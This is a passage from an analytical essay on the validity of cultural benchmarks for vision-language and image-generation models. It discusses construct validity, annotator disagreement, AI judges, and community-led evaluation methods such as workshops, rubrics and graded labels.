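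People can also adopt the labels officials give them, as the anthropologist Gerd Baumann found in Southall, a district of London. Local politicians and officials divided residents into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Many older people identified more with a region such as Punjab or Gujarat, or with a particular Caribbean island, and some younger ones were developing a shared "Asian" identity. But residents also used the five official categories. Baumann thought the scheme was seriously misleading, but that he couldn't simply dismiss it because it had become part of how people described themselves.

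Evaluators may not need even strategic essentialism. Phillips recommends the philosopher Iris Marion Young's distinction between a group and a "series". Members of a group recognise one another and share a purpose, while people in a series are connected only by the circumstances they face. In Young's account, women need not have a common experience or identity, but social structures still affect them all in some way.

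People who ask a VLM questions in Urdu form a series of this kind. They may disagree about religion, food and politics, and some may never think of themselves as Urdu speakers first, but they all get worse answers if the model processes Urdu badly. An evaluator can therefore label them as a group without claiming anything about what they believe or how they live. The idea fits questions about Urdu customs less well, because the evaluator still has to decide whose customs they are.

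## What a score on a cultural benchmark can and cannot show

Even if an evaluator can defend the label "India-Urdu", a model's score of 60% on questions with that label has several possible explanations. The model may know little about the lives of Urdu speakers in India. But the questions may also have been unusually hard, the print on a shop sign may have been too small to read, or most Urdu speakers may disagree with the annotators about the right answers.

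These are doubts about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021) brought this idea from the social sciences into research on algorithmic fairness. A construct is something researchers care about but can't observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status. They have to infer it from something they can observe, such as income, and the inference relies on assumptions. A retired couple with a valuable house and a small pension would look poor if income were the only measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from this kind of mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

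For a cultural benchmark, the construct might be "understanding of Indian culture", and evaluators observe the share of correct answers. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and break it into several parts. Content validity depends on whether the questions cover the whole construct. Discriminant validity depends on whether the score also reflects things outside the construct, such as skill at reading small print. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. Reliability is a separate property that only requires a test to give similar results when repeated, even if those results are wrong.

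CVQA's early results illustrate the problem of discriminant validity. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.5% on VQAv2, a general VQA benchmark, but only 48.9% on CVQA in English, and Romero and colleagues took the drop as a sign that culturally specific questions are hard for the model. But LLaVA also scored 50.0% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. VizWiz doesn't test culture, so a low score alone doesn't show that culture caused a model's mistakes. A better check would be to ask ordinary questions about CVQA's photographs. If a model can describe the shape and colour of a sweet but can't name it, poor visual perception is an unlikely explanation for the mistake.

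### What the questions leave out

In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should learn from fields with a long history of interpreting images, including semiotics (the study of signs). They compare CVQA's questions about a Philippine rice cake with the questions these fields would suggest.

| Subject | Covered by CVQA's questions on this image | Example |
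|---|---|---|
| The object | Yes | What is the rice cake called? |
| Occasion | Yes | When do people usually sell it? |
| Appearance | No | What colour is the main item? |
| Arrangement | No | Do people eat the items on the plate together? |
| Symbolism | No | Does the food have religious or cultural significance? |
| People | No | Who usually makes it or eats it? |
| Production | No | Does it come from a home kitchen, a street stall or a factory? |

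Suppose a model got 95% of questions about names and occasions right, and an evaluator gave all seven subjects equal weight. The model's score on the full set could be anywhere from 27% to 99%, depending on the other five subjects. The lowest values are unlikely, because training data that covers the name of a dish probably also includes something about who makes it. But that is a guess about the training data, and the 95% provides no evidence for it.

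The missing subjects matter to people who eat *puto bumbong*. Filipinos traditionally buy the cake outside churches around the dawn masses in the nine days before Christmas. A model with no information about the masses could pick "the Christmas season" from four options, then describe a churchyard stall as part of a night market.

Yadav and colleagues draw on the French critic Roland Barthes, who separated what an image literally shows from what it suggests to people who share a culture. In his example, the tomatoes, net bag and colours in a pasta advertisement suggest Italianness. Most questions about the names of things test only the literal level, but a model can also misjudge what an image suggests. A circle made with the thumb and forefinger means "OK" to Americans but is offensive in Turkey and Brazil, so a model could describe a photograph of the gesture accurately and still recommend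 it for a Turkish billboard.

One image can't show how common these gaps are. CVQA has at most three questions per image, so no image could cover all seven subjects, and questions about symbolism may appear elsewhere in the set. Yadav and colleagues believe the gap exists in many datasets, but a count of subjects across a whole benchmark would be better evidence. Not all seven subjects belong in a test of culture. CVQA's checkers looked for questions that weren't cultural, and the question about colour would be an obvious candidate for removal. It would be more useful for checking whether the model can see the food.

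Deeper questions also have less certain answers. Almost every Filipino who knows the cake would give it the same name, but people might disagree about who usually makes it, because families and towns differ. Improving a test's content validity may therefore make its answers less reliable. An evaluator who can't conduct the interviews needed to settle such questions can still narrow her claim by reporting a score for "names and seasons of Philippine food", which her questions support, instead of the more impressive "Philippine culture".

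### Harder questions or a weaker model

Comparing two countries raises a different problem. Romero and colleagues warn that some regions are more likely to have simple questions about what something is, while others have questions that require deeper cultural knowledge, so comparisons between countries "might not always be fair". In a simplified model, a score is the model's ability with a country's culture minus the difficulty of that country's questions:

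s = a − d

The gap between countries 1 and 2 is then

s₁ − s₂ = (a₁ − a₂) − (d₁ − d₂)

Suppose a model scores 20 points higher for Italy than for Vietnam. If the Vietnamese questions are 15 points harder, the model's ability differs by 5 points. If they are 10 points easier, its ability differs by 30. The evaluator sees the same 20-point gap in both cases, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't help her tell them apart.

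Exam boards solve a similar problem by repeating some questions in different years' papers. If pupils do worse on the repeated questions, the pupils have changed, not just the paper. This is hard to do with culture, because a question about ravioli is not equivalent to one about spring rolls. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) came close by asking people from 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about everyday life, with only the place name changed. Even then, the same question could be easy in one place and odd in another. Asked for the most popular indoor sport, all five Americans named basketball, but three of the five Ethiopians said they didn't know.

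Another solution is to give local people the same questions and compare their scores with the model's. For example, a model might score 80% in one country and 60% in another, while local people score 98% and 74%.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 80% | 60% |
| Local people's score | 98% | 74% |
| Model's score divided by local score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| The same ratio after removing lucky guesses | 0.75 | 0.71 |
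| Local score minus model's score | 18 points | 14 points |
| Model's errors divided by local people's errors | 10 | 1.5 |

Dividing the model's score in each country by the local people's score almost eliminates the 20-point gap, which suggests that Country B had harder questions. With four options per question, an evaluator can adjust for lucky guesses by subtracting 25 points from each score before dividing, and a small gap returns. If she instead subtracts the model's score from the local score, the model looks slightly worse in Country A. If she compares mistakes, it looks much worse there, because it makes ten times as many as local people do. Each of these methods is reasonable, so an evaluator should choose one before she sees the results and publish the four original scores.

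Whether the correction is fair depends on why local people missed 26% of the questions in Country B. It is fair if the answer key was wrong or the photographs were ambiguous. But suppose the questions were about the Oromo festival of Irreecha, and the local people who answered them were Amharic speakers in Addis Ababa, who got half of them right. A model that scored 41% would have a ratio of 0.82 and appear to do as well as it did in Country A. Oromo people might have answered nearly all of the questions correctly, so the correction would hide the model's poor performance on their culture.

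The correction also doesn't change the number of wrong answers a user gets. Someone in Country B who asks 100 such questions still gets 40 wrong answers, compared with 20 for someone in Country A. A human score of 74% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the ratio for Country B could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92.

Scores from local people are still worth collecting, if only because they reveal bad questions. CVQA's main results report scores only for models, but its teams already had a second person check every item. Future benchmark makers could get a rough human score with little extra work by having the checker answer each question before seeing the answer key.

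### A 65-point gap between Taiwan and Japan

*EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in scores that looks too large to attribute to the questions. The benchmark has more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from civil service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India, and from official samples for the European Union's exams. The models saw only a scanned image of each question, in its original language and layout. Gemini-3-Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's questions and 31.3% on Japan's, not far above guessing.

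The exams differ in difficulty and in their mix of subjects, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and they have no scores from human candidates. But other models answered the same questions. The difference in difficulty, d₁ − d₂, is the same for every model, so it cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one model's gap from another's.

| Model | Taiwan | Japan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 87.5% | 7.3 points |
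| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.5% | 87.6% | 7.9 points |
| o3 | 93.7% | 82.4% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.3% | 56.7% | 40.6 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 96.1% | 31.3% | 64.8 points |

Gemini-3-Pro's gap is about 57 points larger than those of GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and harder Japanese questions can't explain that difference. The other two models' gaps of 7 or 8 points could come from harder exams or from weaker Japanese, and these scores can't show which.

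Kim and colleagues blame features of Japanese pages such as vertical text, mixed scripts and the small reading aids beside some characters. These may well have confused Gemini-3-Pro, but its predecessor got 87.6% of the same questions right. Part of the problem could also be the scoring. Each model had to stay within a length limit and end its reply with a sentence in a fixed form, and a reply without that sentence counted as wrong. Someone would have to read Gemini-3-Pro's replies to find out whether it misread the pages, reasoned badly or failed to finish.

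The gap also may not be about culture. The 17 subjects include mathematics, physics and engineering, and a circuit diagram works the same way in Tokyo as in Taipei. A Japanese office worker who wants help with scanned documents has good reason to avoid a model with this result, but an evaluator who treated the result as a measure of Japanese culture would be measuring the wrong construct. Kim and colleagues suggest giving models the same questions as typed text or in English translation, which would help separate reading problems from gaps in knowledge.

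Human candidates' scores would be less useful here than they sound. People who sit these exams have often studied for months, and examiners choose questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. An average of 50% could therefore mean the exam worked as intended, and it would be weak evidence of what most people in Japan know.

### Who decides which answers are right

All of these calculations depend on the answer key being correct. In most benchmarks, a few annotators represent everyone the label covers. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that an annotator's choices reflect her own relationship with a culture or religion rather than the whole of it, and that benchmark makers often say little about who the annotators were.

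Readers can see the problem in BLEnD because it is more open than most benchmarks. Its Ethiopian panel was five men under 40, four with master's degrees. When asked what families in Ethiopia like to do with a child at weekends, two said running, and the other recorded answers were washing clothes and cleaning the house. Five mothers might have given very different answers. The United States also had about five answers per question, but these came from a pool of 87 men and women, some over 60.

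A majority vote can hide disagreement among annotators. In BLEnD, an average of 3.16 out of five annotators gave the most popular answer. The short-answer test accepts any answer an annotator gave, but the multiple-choice version treats the most popular one as correct.

High agreement among annotators can mislead evaluators, who often treat it as a sign that the answer key is right. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show why in *Jury Duty*. Their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half showing American scenes and half showing matching scenes from mainland China. Each image is paired with a prompt for a judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers were interested in differences such as attitudes to convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in China with fresh, reliable meals.

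Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the images. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese annotators. But the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. Both groups could tell which culture an image was meant to show, so they disagreed about its merits. An evaluator who had hired only one group would have seen consistent ratings, with no sign that the other group would disagree with many of them.

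The correlation of −0.12 isn't a general measure of how far Americans and Chinese people disagree, because the researchers chose many of the items expecting them to divide the groups. Within each type of image, such as Chinese food, the correlation was weakly positive, between 0.04 and 0.39. It became negative when the researchers combined all the types, probably because each group rated scenes from its own culture more highly, by 2.20 points for the Americans and 0.85 for the Chinese annotators. The researchers found a similar but smaller disagreement when they repeated the test with 30 pairs of real photographs. All ten annotators knew both cultures well, though, and people who knew only one might have disagreed more.

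#### When a model is the judge

Some evaluators use an AI model instead of human raters, as Jang and colleagues did to rate image descriptions for harm. Lee and colleagues tested six AI models as judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, and found two failures.

They call one of these a calibration failure. Only 6% to 16% of the models' ratings were a 1 or 2. Even on the 213 images that the American annotators rated 2 or lower on average, the models gave a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

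The other is an orientation failure, in which the models lean towards one group's standards. Across all images, the models' ratings differed from the Chinese average by 1.03 points and from the American average by 1.37. Almost all of this lean came from the Chinese scenes, where the differences were 0.94 and 1.83 points, respectively. On American scenes, the models' ratings were slightly closer to the American average.

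These two failures are hard to separate. Each group liked its own culture's scenes better, so a model that rated everything generously would seem to agree with the Chinese annotators on Chinese scenes and with the Americans on American ones. To test this, the researchers told the models to answer as Americans. Five of the six models' ratings still stayed closer to those of the Chinese annotators on Chinese scenes, which the researchers take as evidence of a separate lean. But even under the most effective American prompts, the models gave low ratings only 22% to 27% of the time on images that the Americans disliked, so a continued reluctance to criticise could explain some of the remaining lean.

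Showing the models five sample ratings slightly increased their lean on Chinese scenes, whether the samples came from American or Chinese annotators. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. Saying that a judge agrees with humans is incomplete when one group would rate an image 2 and the other would rate it 4.

### Where the figures of 79% and 12% come from

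People often cite scores without the conditions that produced them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence for policymakers, states that AI models in one study correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

The figures match two averages in BLEnD, 79.22% and 12.18%. Myung and colleagues got these averages by testing 16 language models, released in 2023 and 2024, on text-only questions. The models answered the American questions in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic. The sentence in the safety report leaves out this difference in language, although the passage around it is about both languages and cultures. The omission matters because the models did better on the Ethiopian questions when they were asked in English.

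The scoring also favoured the United States. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched anything on the panel's list, and the lists averaged 4.38 answers per American question but 2.55 per Ethiopian one. Myung and colleagues add that the automatic matching misses some correct answers because words can take many forms.

Harder questions are a less likely explanation. On average, 3.18 of the five Americans and 3.09 of the five Ethiopians gave the most popular answer, and "I don't know" was slightly less common among the Ethiopians. These figures are only a rough substitute for a local human score, but they suggest that the Ethiopians found the questions about as clear as the Americans did.

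The multiple-choice version, which is entirely in English, removes differences in language and list length. Models still did better on countries with a large online presence.

| Claim | Support from BLEnD |
|---|---|
| In 2024, typical models answered questions about Ethiopia in Amharic far worse than questions about the United States in English | Strong, though the scoring probably exaggerates the gap |
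| Those models knew less about everyday life in Ethiopia than in the United States | Good, because the English results follow the same pattern |
| They knew less than a sixth as much about Ethiopian culture as about American culture | None, because 12% and 79% also reflect the language and the answer lists |
| They served Oromo speakers in Ethiopia as badly as Amharic speakers | None, because the test had no questions in Oromo |
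| Today's vision-language models have a 67-point gap | None, because the test used older models and no images |

A policymaker could reasonably cite the original figures in support of funding better Amharic language data, but would need another test to find out whether a current model can recognise a photograph of an Ethiopian coffee ceremony. Adding "in English" and "in Amharic" to the sentence would have prevented the most likely misunderstanding.

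### What a rough measure can still expose

People who build benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still defend their work. An evaluator can tell that developers have neglected a community if the gap in scores is too large for the test's known faults to explain, even if the test doesn't precisely measure how well a model understands that community's culture.

BLEnD passes that test for Ethiopia. The faults would have to account for most of the 67 points, and the English results suggest that they don't. Some of the rival explanations also amount to neglect. If the models failed mainly because they were bad at Amharic, they would still be failing people who ask questions in Amharic. Even GPT-4, the best model in the study, had a 57-point gap between countries. Waiting for a perfect benchmark would have left these problems undocumented, probably for longest in the communities with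 the least data.

The smaller the gap between a model's scores for two countries, the more easily a difference in question difficulty could explain it. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions about Chile and 56% on questions about Colombia. If the Colombian questions are four points harder, the model could know both countries equally well. Without local people's scores on the same questions, ranking the two results has little value.

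Low scores on a cultural benchmark are easier to defend as evidence than high ones. A very low score on questions that local people find easy is a good reason to look for a problem. A high score applies only to the topics the questions covered, and it becomes less informative if developers train their models on similar questions. For example, a model could learn the names of Philippine rice cakes without getting better at describing what happens outside a church there before Christmas.

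Evaluators can learn more from a rough measure by reading the wrong answers. Myung and colleagues had people examine a sample of GPT-4's mistakes. About 48% of those on Ethiopia were stereotypical, often because the model offered something traditional without understanding the context. For West Java, it kept answering questions about food with *seblak*, a well-known local dish. Most of its wrong answers about North Korea reflected a South Korean point of view, and some used words found only in the South. More text about famous Javanese dishes would not reduce the stereotypical answers about Ethiopia, and more text in Korean could make the South Korean slant in answers about North Korea worse.

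## Ways to evaluate without one fixed label per culture

Evaluators usually start from a test in which each item has one label and one right answer, but researchers have found several ways to relax these conditions. An item can have several labels, or a label for what an object does instead of where it comes from. The people shown in the images can decide what counts as right, or evaluators can publish the full range of their answers. Evaluators can also test whether a product works for particular users instead of trying to measure culture in general.

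### Several labels, each with a degree

A djembe is a goblet-shaped drum from West Africa that people now play in many other places. In CVQA, a photograph of one would have to go under a single country-language pair. *CAIRE* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users enter any labels and scores each one separately, from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (highly relevant). Its djembe example uses three regions (West Africa, Caribbean, East Asia), three ethnic groups (Mandinka, Akan, Inuit) and three kinds of music (Mandé drumming, Afrobeat, taiko).

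The scoring takes four steps:

1. Before any test, a model called mSigLIP turns the pictures and descriptions in BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base with about 6 million entries, into lists of numbers.
2. mSigLIP does the same with the photograph of the drum, and a search finds the 20 entries with the most similar pictures. These include the djembe and other drums, such as the ashiko, the kebero and the talking drum.
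3. CAIRE keeps the entry whose name best matches the photograph, in this case "djembe".
4. A VLM receives the photograph, the Wikipedia article about the djembe and one label at a time, and rates how relevant the image is to that label.

Because each rating is independent, the drum can score highly for West Africa, Mandinka and Mandé drumming at once.

Yayavaram and colleagues tested CAIRE on 68 rare items, using label sets ranging from Indian states to Bronze Age civilisations. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a yes and calculated F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a tool finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. CAIRE scored 65.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its VLM. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.0 without the knowledge base, and GPT-4o mini, the best of the other models, scored 43.1.

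This is a large improvement, but the test favours CAIRE. GPT-4o wrote the answer key and the researchers checked it against Wikipedia, which is also CAIRE's source of information. In an earlier version of the paper, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) reported that CAIRE linked 86% of the images to exactly the right entry. When they supplied the correct articles, F1 rose only to 77.7, so wrong links explain about a third of the shortfall from 100. A version given the article but not the photograph scored 68.9, slightly more than the version given both. This suggests a risk in using CAIRE to evaluate text-to-image models, because a badly drawn djembe could get the same high score as a good one if CAIRE still recognised it as a djembe.

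A second test compared CAIRE's scores with ratings from about 200 annotators in ten countries, who judged how relevant 400 images of subjects such as breakfast and weddings were to their own country. CAIRE's scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings for photographs and 0.56 for AI-generated images. Qwen alone reached 0.61 and 0.52, so looking things up helped much less with everyday subjects than with rare ones. The correlations were lower for Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria than for India. All the ratings were by country, so no Mandinka annotators checked the scores for a label such as "Mandinka".

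Graded labels can still be useful in a fairness evaluation. An evaluator could turn each relevance score r into a weight, w = (r − 1)/4, and calculate a group's score as

s(g) = sum of the weights of the correctly answered items / sum of all the weights

If three photographs have relevance scores of 5, 3 and 1 for West Africa, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. A model that answers only the first correctly scores 1/1.5, or 67%. A photograph of manti could count fully for both Turkey and Armenia, so the evaluator wouldn't have to choose between them. But groups that share many items will tend to have similar scores, which could make a model look fairer than it is.

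### Labels for what an object does

Objects in the Dollar Street photographs can also be labeled by their function. A French bed and a Malawian straw mat are both used for sleeping. Nwatu and colleagues sorted such objects by function in their Culture Affordance Atlas ("affordance" is a psychology term for what an object allows someone to do). The atlas covers 46 functions and 288 objects in seven broad areas of life, including cooking and hygiene. One object can have several functions. Charcoal, for example, is a fuel in a photograph from Togo and a tooth cleaner in one from Malawi.

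Language models did much of the relabelling. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each topic's function. Another model described each photograph, and GPT-4 picked out the object that served the function. The researchers corrected 1,458 object names by hand and backed every pairing of object and function with at least one published source, usually an ethnography. In a check by 21 people from seven countries, the descriptions fitted the photographs 90% of the time.

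Nwatu and colleagues measured the effect on income gaps by having CLIP search the whole collection. If a topic had 200 photographs, CLIP retrieved the 200 images that best matched the topic's name, and the researchers counted how many belonged to that topic. When they searched with the description of the function instead, the gap in retrieval between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2.

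However, the descriptions also lowered the share of photographs that CLIP found overall. For example, a search for an object that cleans dishes returned cutlery and tableware. A gap can shrink because a model gets worse for the better-served group. If CLIP's success rate fell from 60% to 45% for rich homes and from 40% to 35% for poor ones, the gap would halve even though CLIP did worse for both. When the search combined the name and the function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", CLIP found clearly more of the photographs from poorer homes and only slightly fewer of those from richer ones.

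Function labels suit stoves and beds better than clothes or festivals. A wedding sari and a raincoat both cover the body, but people choose a wedding sari for other reasons. Evaluators who use function labels also still need to group people. Nwatu and colleagues needed Dollar Street's record of each home's income to show that the gap had narrowed.

The atlas may be most useful for finding what other tests omit. The researchers searched the category lists of seven well-known image datasets for the atlas's 100 rarest objects, such as the calabash. ImageNet had 8 of them, Open Images had 61, and 34 were in none of the seven. A model's score on those datasets can't show whether it recognises these 34 objects, however the evaluator labels cultures.

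### Communities set the standard

CAIRE and the atlas change the labels, but researchers and their models still determine which answers are right. Four recent projects on text-to-image models gave the people whose lives the images show more say in that decision.

#### Thick evaluation

Qadri and colleagues call their South Asian workshops "thick evaluations", after Geertz's thick description. In a thick evaluation, people say what an image means to them and can argue about it, whereas a thin evaluation compares the image with a fixed standard. Of the 37 participants, 15 were from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka. Local research partners looked for people who differed in ways that mattered in each country, such as whether they belonged to a religious minority.

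Participants learned about their own country by talking in a group. In the Pakistani workshop, one person described ten days of celebrations for Nauroz, the spring new year, with egg-breaking contests in the northern town of Skardu. Another associated the festival with music and sport, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. If three annotators had given these answers separately, an evaluator might have attributed the differences to carelessness.

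Participants also disagreed about what a good picture was for. Some Pakistani participants wanted stray cats and electricity poles left in, but pointed out that an ambassador would want them removed. A woman from Kashmir objected to the usual idea of diversity. Adding women in hijabs might make a set of American pictures more diverse, but Muslims are the majority where she lives, so she also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

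Qadri and colleagues describe these disagreements in detail but don't calculate a disagreement rate. They also didn't try to automate the judgements, which would be hard because participants sometimes couldn't explain what was wrong with an image beyond saying it had "a vibe". The researchers accept that workshops don't scale well and would keep thin tests for things with one correct form, such as landmarks.

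#### Rubrics from community workshops

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking something. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, wrote rubrics with ten blind or low-vision people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects:

- a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille
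- from Tamil Nadu, the *mridangam*, a drum, and *pallanguzhi*, a board game
- from Kerala, the Kasavu sari, which is off-white with a gold border, and the *chundan vallam*, a long racing boat with a raised prow

In hour-long online workshops, participants judged whether each of 10 to 16 images could represent a given object to the public, then listed what mattered most. They cared about whether the object would work and whether someone could mistake it for something else. A guide cane that looked like a wooden walking stick failed on both counts. One participant said of the sari, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

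Participants disagreed on 33% of the images, so the researchers left out the most disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. The final rubrics each have about five to ten yes-or-no criteria, and an image must meet all of them to pass. The results matched the majority's opinion on more than 80% of the workshop images, but this is weak evidence because the rubrics were based on those same opinions.

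Johnson and colleagues then applied the rubrics to 50 new images of each object from five image models. A researcher and GPT-4o separately marked every image, and they agreed on 78% to 88% of them, depending on the object. But so few images passed that failing every image would usually have matched the researcher's marks at least as often as GPT-4o did, as the last column shows.

| Object | Passed by the researcher | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from failing every image |
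|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan vallam* | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o clearly beat this lazy judge only on the guide cane. It recognised just 22% of the acceptable *pallanguzhi* boards. It was reliable on simple visual criteria, such as the colour of a cane (98% agreement), but not on shapes and materials, such as whether braille dots formed a valid pattern (39%). A newer model might do much better, but testing that would require repeating the comparison with people.

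The workshops still produced criteria that a language model alone had not. GPT-4o's own rubric for the sari was fairly good, but its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback. Real notetakers may have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so factual accuracy alone could not determine which to show. The blind participants preferred pictures with braille keys, partly because this fitted their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

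#### A six-step evaluation in eight countries

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers began by reviewing 27 studies and planned to turn the resulting list of cultural elements into a benchmark. In three online workshops, 34 participants added items such as gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. But some participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, and the researchers changed their plan.

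Their new method has six steps. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are, agree on the wording of the prompts, and note what they expect to see. They then generate at least three images per model, judge each one against their notes, and discuss the results with others from the same culture. The researchers tried this on their own cultures, in Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda, with two or three outside evaluators for each. Writing down expectations first is sensible because people can easily convince themselves, after seeing an image, that it was what they had in mind.

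People made all the judgements, and they often saw different things in the same picture. In the earlier workshops, participants discussed an image of children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought it reflected daily life in rural Africa, while a British participant noticed that the children looked regimented compared with those in another image, who seemed to be enjoying a museum. A Rohingya man from Myanmar complained that he had tried almost every AI platform and couldn't get any picture that looked Rohingya.

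#### Scorers trained for one community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) goes furthest towards automation. The researchers worked with two disability organisations in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and with an organisation for little people in the United States. Each had already built a library of about 400 real photographs, with descriptions, to show how its members wanted to appear. The Kenyan blindness organisation, for example, wanted images of blind students in education and work, because many people there think educating blind children is pointless.

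The researchers chose 100 descriptions from each library and had three image models draw each one. A lead chosen by each organisation rated the images from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings to train a separate AI judge for each community. These judges matched the leads' ratings significantly better than standard image metrics and untrained AI judges did. They also worked as filters for poor images. The judges' accuracy levelled off at around 300 ratings, and the judge for an organisation that supplied fewer was unreliable.

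Each community had only one rater, so disagreement between raters can't be measured. The researchers defend this by saying that the leads had spent a long time building agreement among members before rating anything. This is a reasonable way for an organisation to present a shared view, but members who lost an argument while the library was being developed have no further influence on the scores. The researchers also removed images with deformed bodies to spare the leads from seeing them, so nobody knows how well the scorers would handle such images.

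| Method | Who took part | What they judged | Disagreement | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | 37 people in three South Asian countries | Images from their own prompts | Described, not counted | Not attempted |
| Johnson and colleagues | 27 people in three communities | Images of six objects | On 33% of images | Convincing for one object of six |
| Kiden and colleagues | 59 people from 19 countries | Images of their own cultures | Explored in discussion | Not part of the method |
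| Community scorers | Three disability organisations | About 300 images each, rated by one lead | Settled before the rating | Better than standard metrics, given enough ratings |

The two projects with automated judges also did the most to remove disagreement, one by dropping disputed criteria and the other by using a single rater. An AI judge is easier to train and check when there is one right answer to copy. Evaluators who automate a community's judgement should record the community's disagreements, because the automated score won't contain them.

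### Reporting the spread of answers

An evaluator can publish disagreements instead of settling them. Suppose she asks 100 people in India what they would bring to the parents of a new baby, and 40 say jewellery, 35 clothes and 25 sweets. She then asks two models the same question many times.

| | Jewellery | Clothes | Sweets | Score if only the top answer counts | Distance from the people's answers |
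|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | 25% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Model B | 45% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.05 |

The distance in the last column is half the sum of the differences between the model's shares and the people's shares:

distance = ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …)

The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It ranks Model B above Model A. If only the most common answer counts, Model A ranks higher because it gets full marks for repeating a single custom, while Model B loses more than half its marks for reflecting how people differ.

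The same idea works for sets of images. The Pakistani participant who wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society" was in effect asking for a certain mix of pictures, which can't be judged from any single one.

A national spread can hide regional differences. If everyone in one region brings jewellery and everyone in an equally large region brings clothes, the national split is 50–50, just as it would be if people in both regions were evenly divided. A model that names each gift half the time would match the national figures in both cases, but in the first it would be wrong half the time for every user who had said where she lived. Evaluators should report the spread within each group as well as overall.

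This method needs far more people than a benchmark with one right answer. With five respondents, the margin of error on a 50% share is about 44 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 10. The method also gives misleading results for questions of fact. If a third of respondents get the name of a temple wrong, a model shouldn't copy them. People may also want pictures to show something other than what most of them do. Most blind Kenyans might not have a professional job, but their organisation has good reasons for wanting pictures of those who do.

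### Aiming at localization

Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers aim for localization instead of general cultural competence. The intended users can be a much smaller group than a national market. For example, a health department in Tamil Nadu might want a VLM to help village health workers read medicine packets. An evaluator could give some of these workers 100 packets and count how often the model gives the right dose in Tamil they understand, without having to decide whether Tamil Nadu is a culture.

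She would still need groups to check for fairness, but she could use the task to decide which ones matter. For example, workers with cheap phones take blurrier photos, and those who speak a local dialect may phrase their questions differently. Everyone involved would also know from a low score what had gone wrong and for whom.

Localization is a less convincing goal for text-to-image models, because the people they depict are often not the people who use them. A travel agency in London might like a model that puts a palm tree and a racing boat in every picture of Kerala. The model would suit its users, but people in Kerala might find the pictures as tiresome as Qadri and colleagues' participants found the ones they saw.

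Companies also choose which places to localize for, and they have little commercial reason to choose small or poor communities. If no company plans to launch a product in Oromo, no one will run a localization test with Oromo speakers, so their neglect won't show up as a low score.

### Costs that the alternatives share

Replacing country labels with finer ones repeats the problem on a smaller scale. Kerala's Hindus, Muslims and Christians differ in their weddings and much of their cooking, so the label "Kerala" simplifies their lives just as "India" does. Finer labels also multiply the number of groups quickly. An evaluator who divided India by 28 states, six religions and urban or rural residence would have 336 groups. With as many questions as all of CVQA, she could give each group about 31, and a group's score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. CAIRE reduces this problem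 because one image can count for several labels. A spread of answers also helps because it shows variation without naming every subgroup, but it doesn't show which people the model serves badly.

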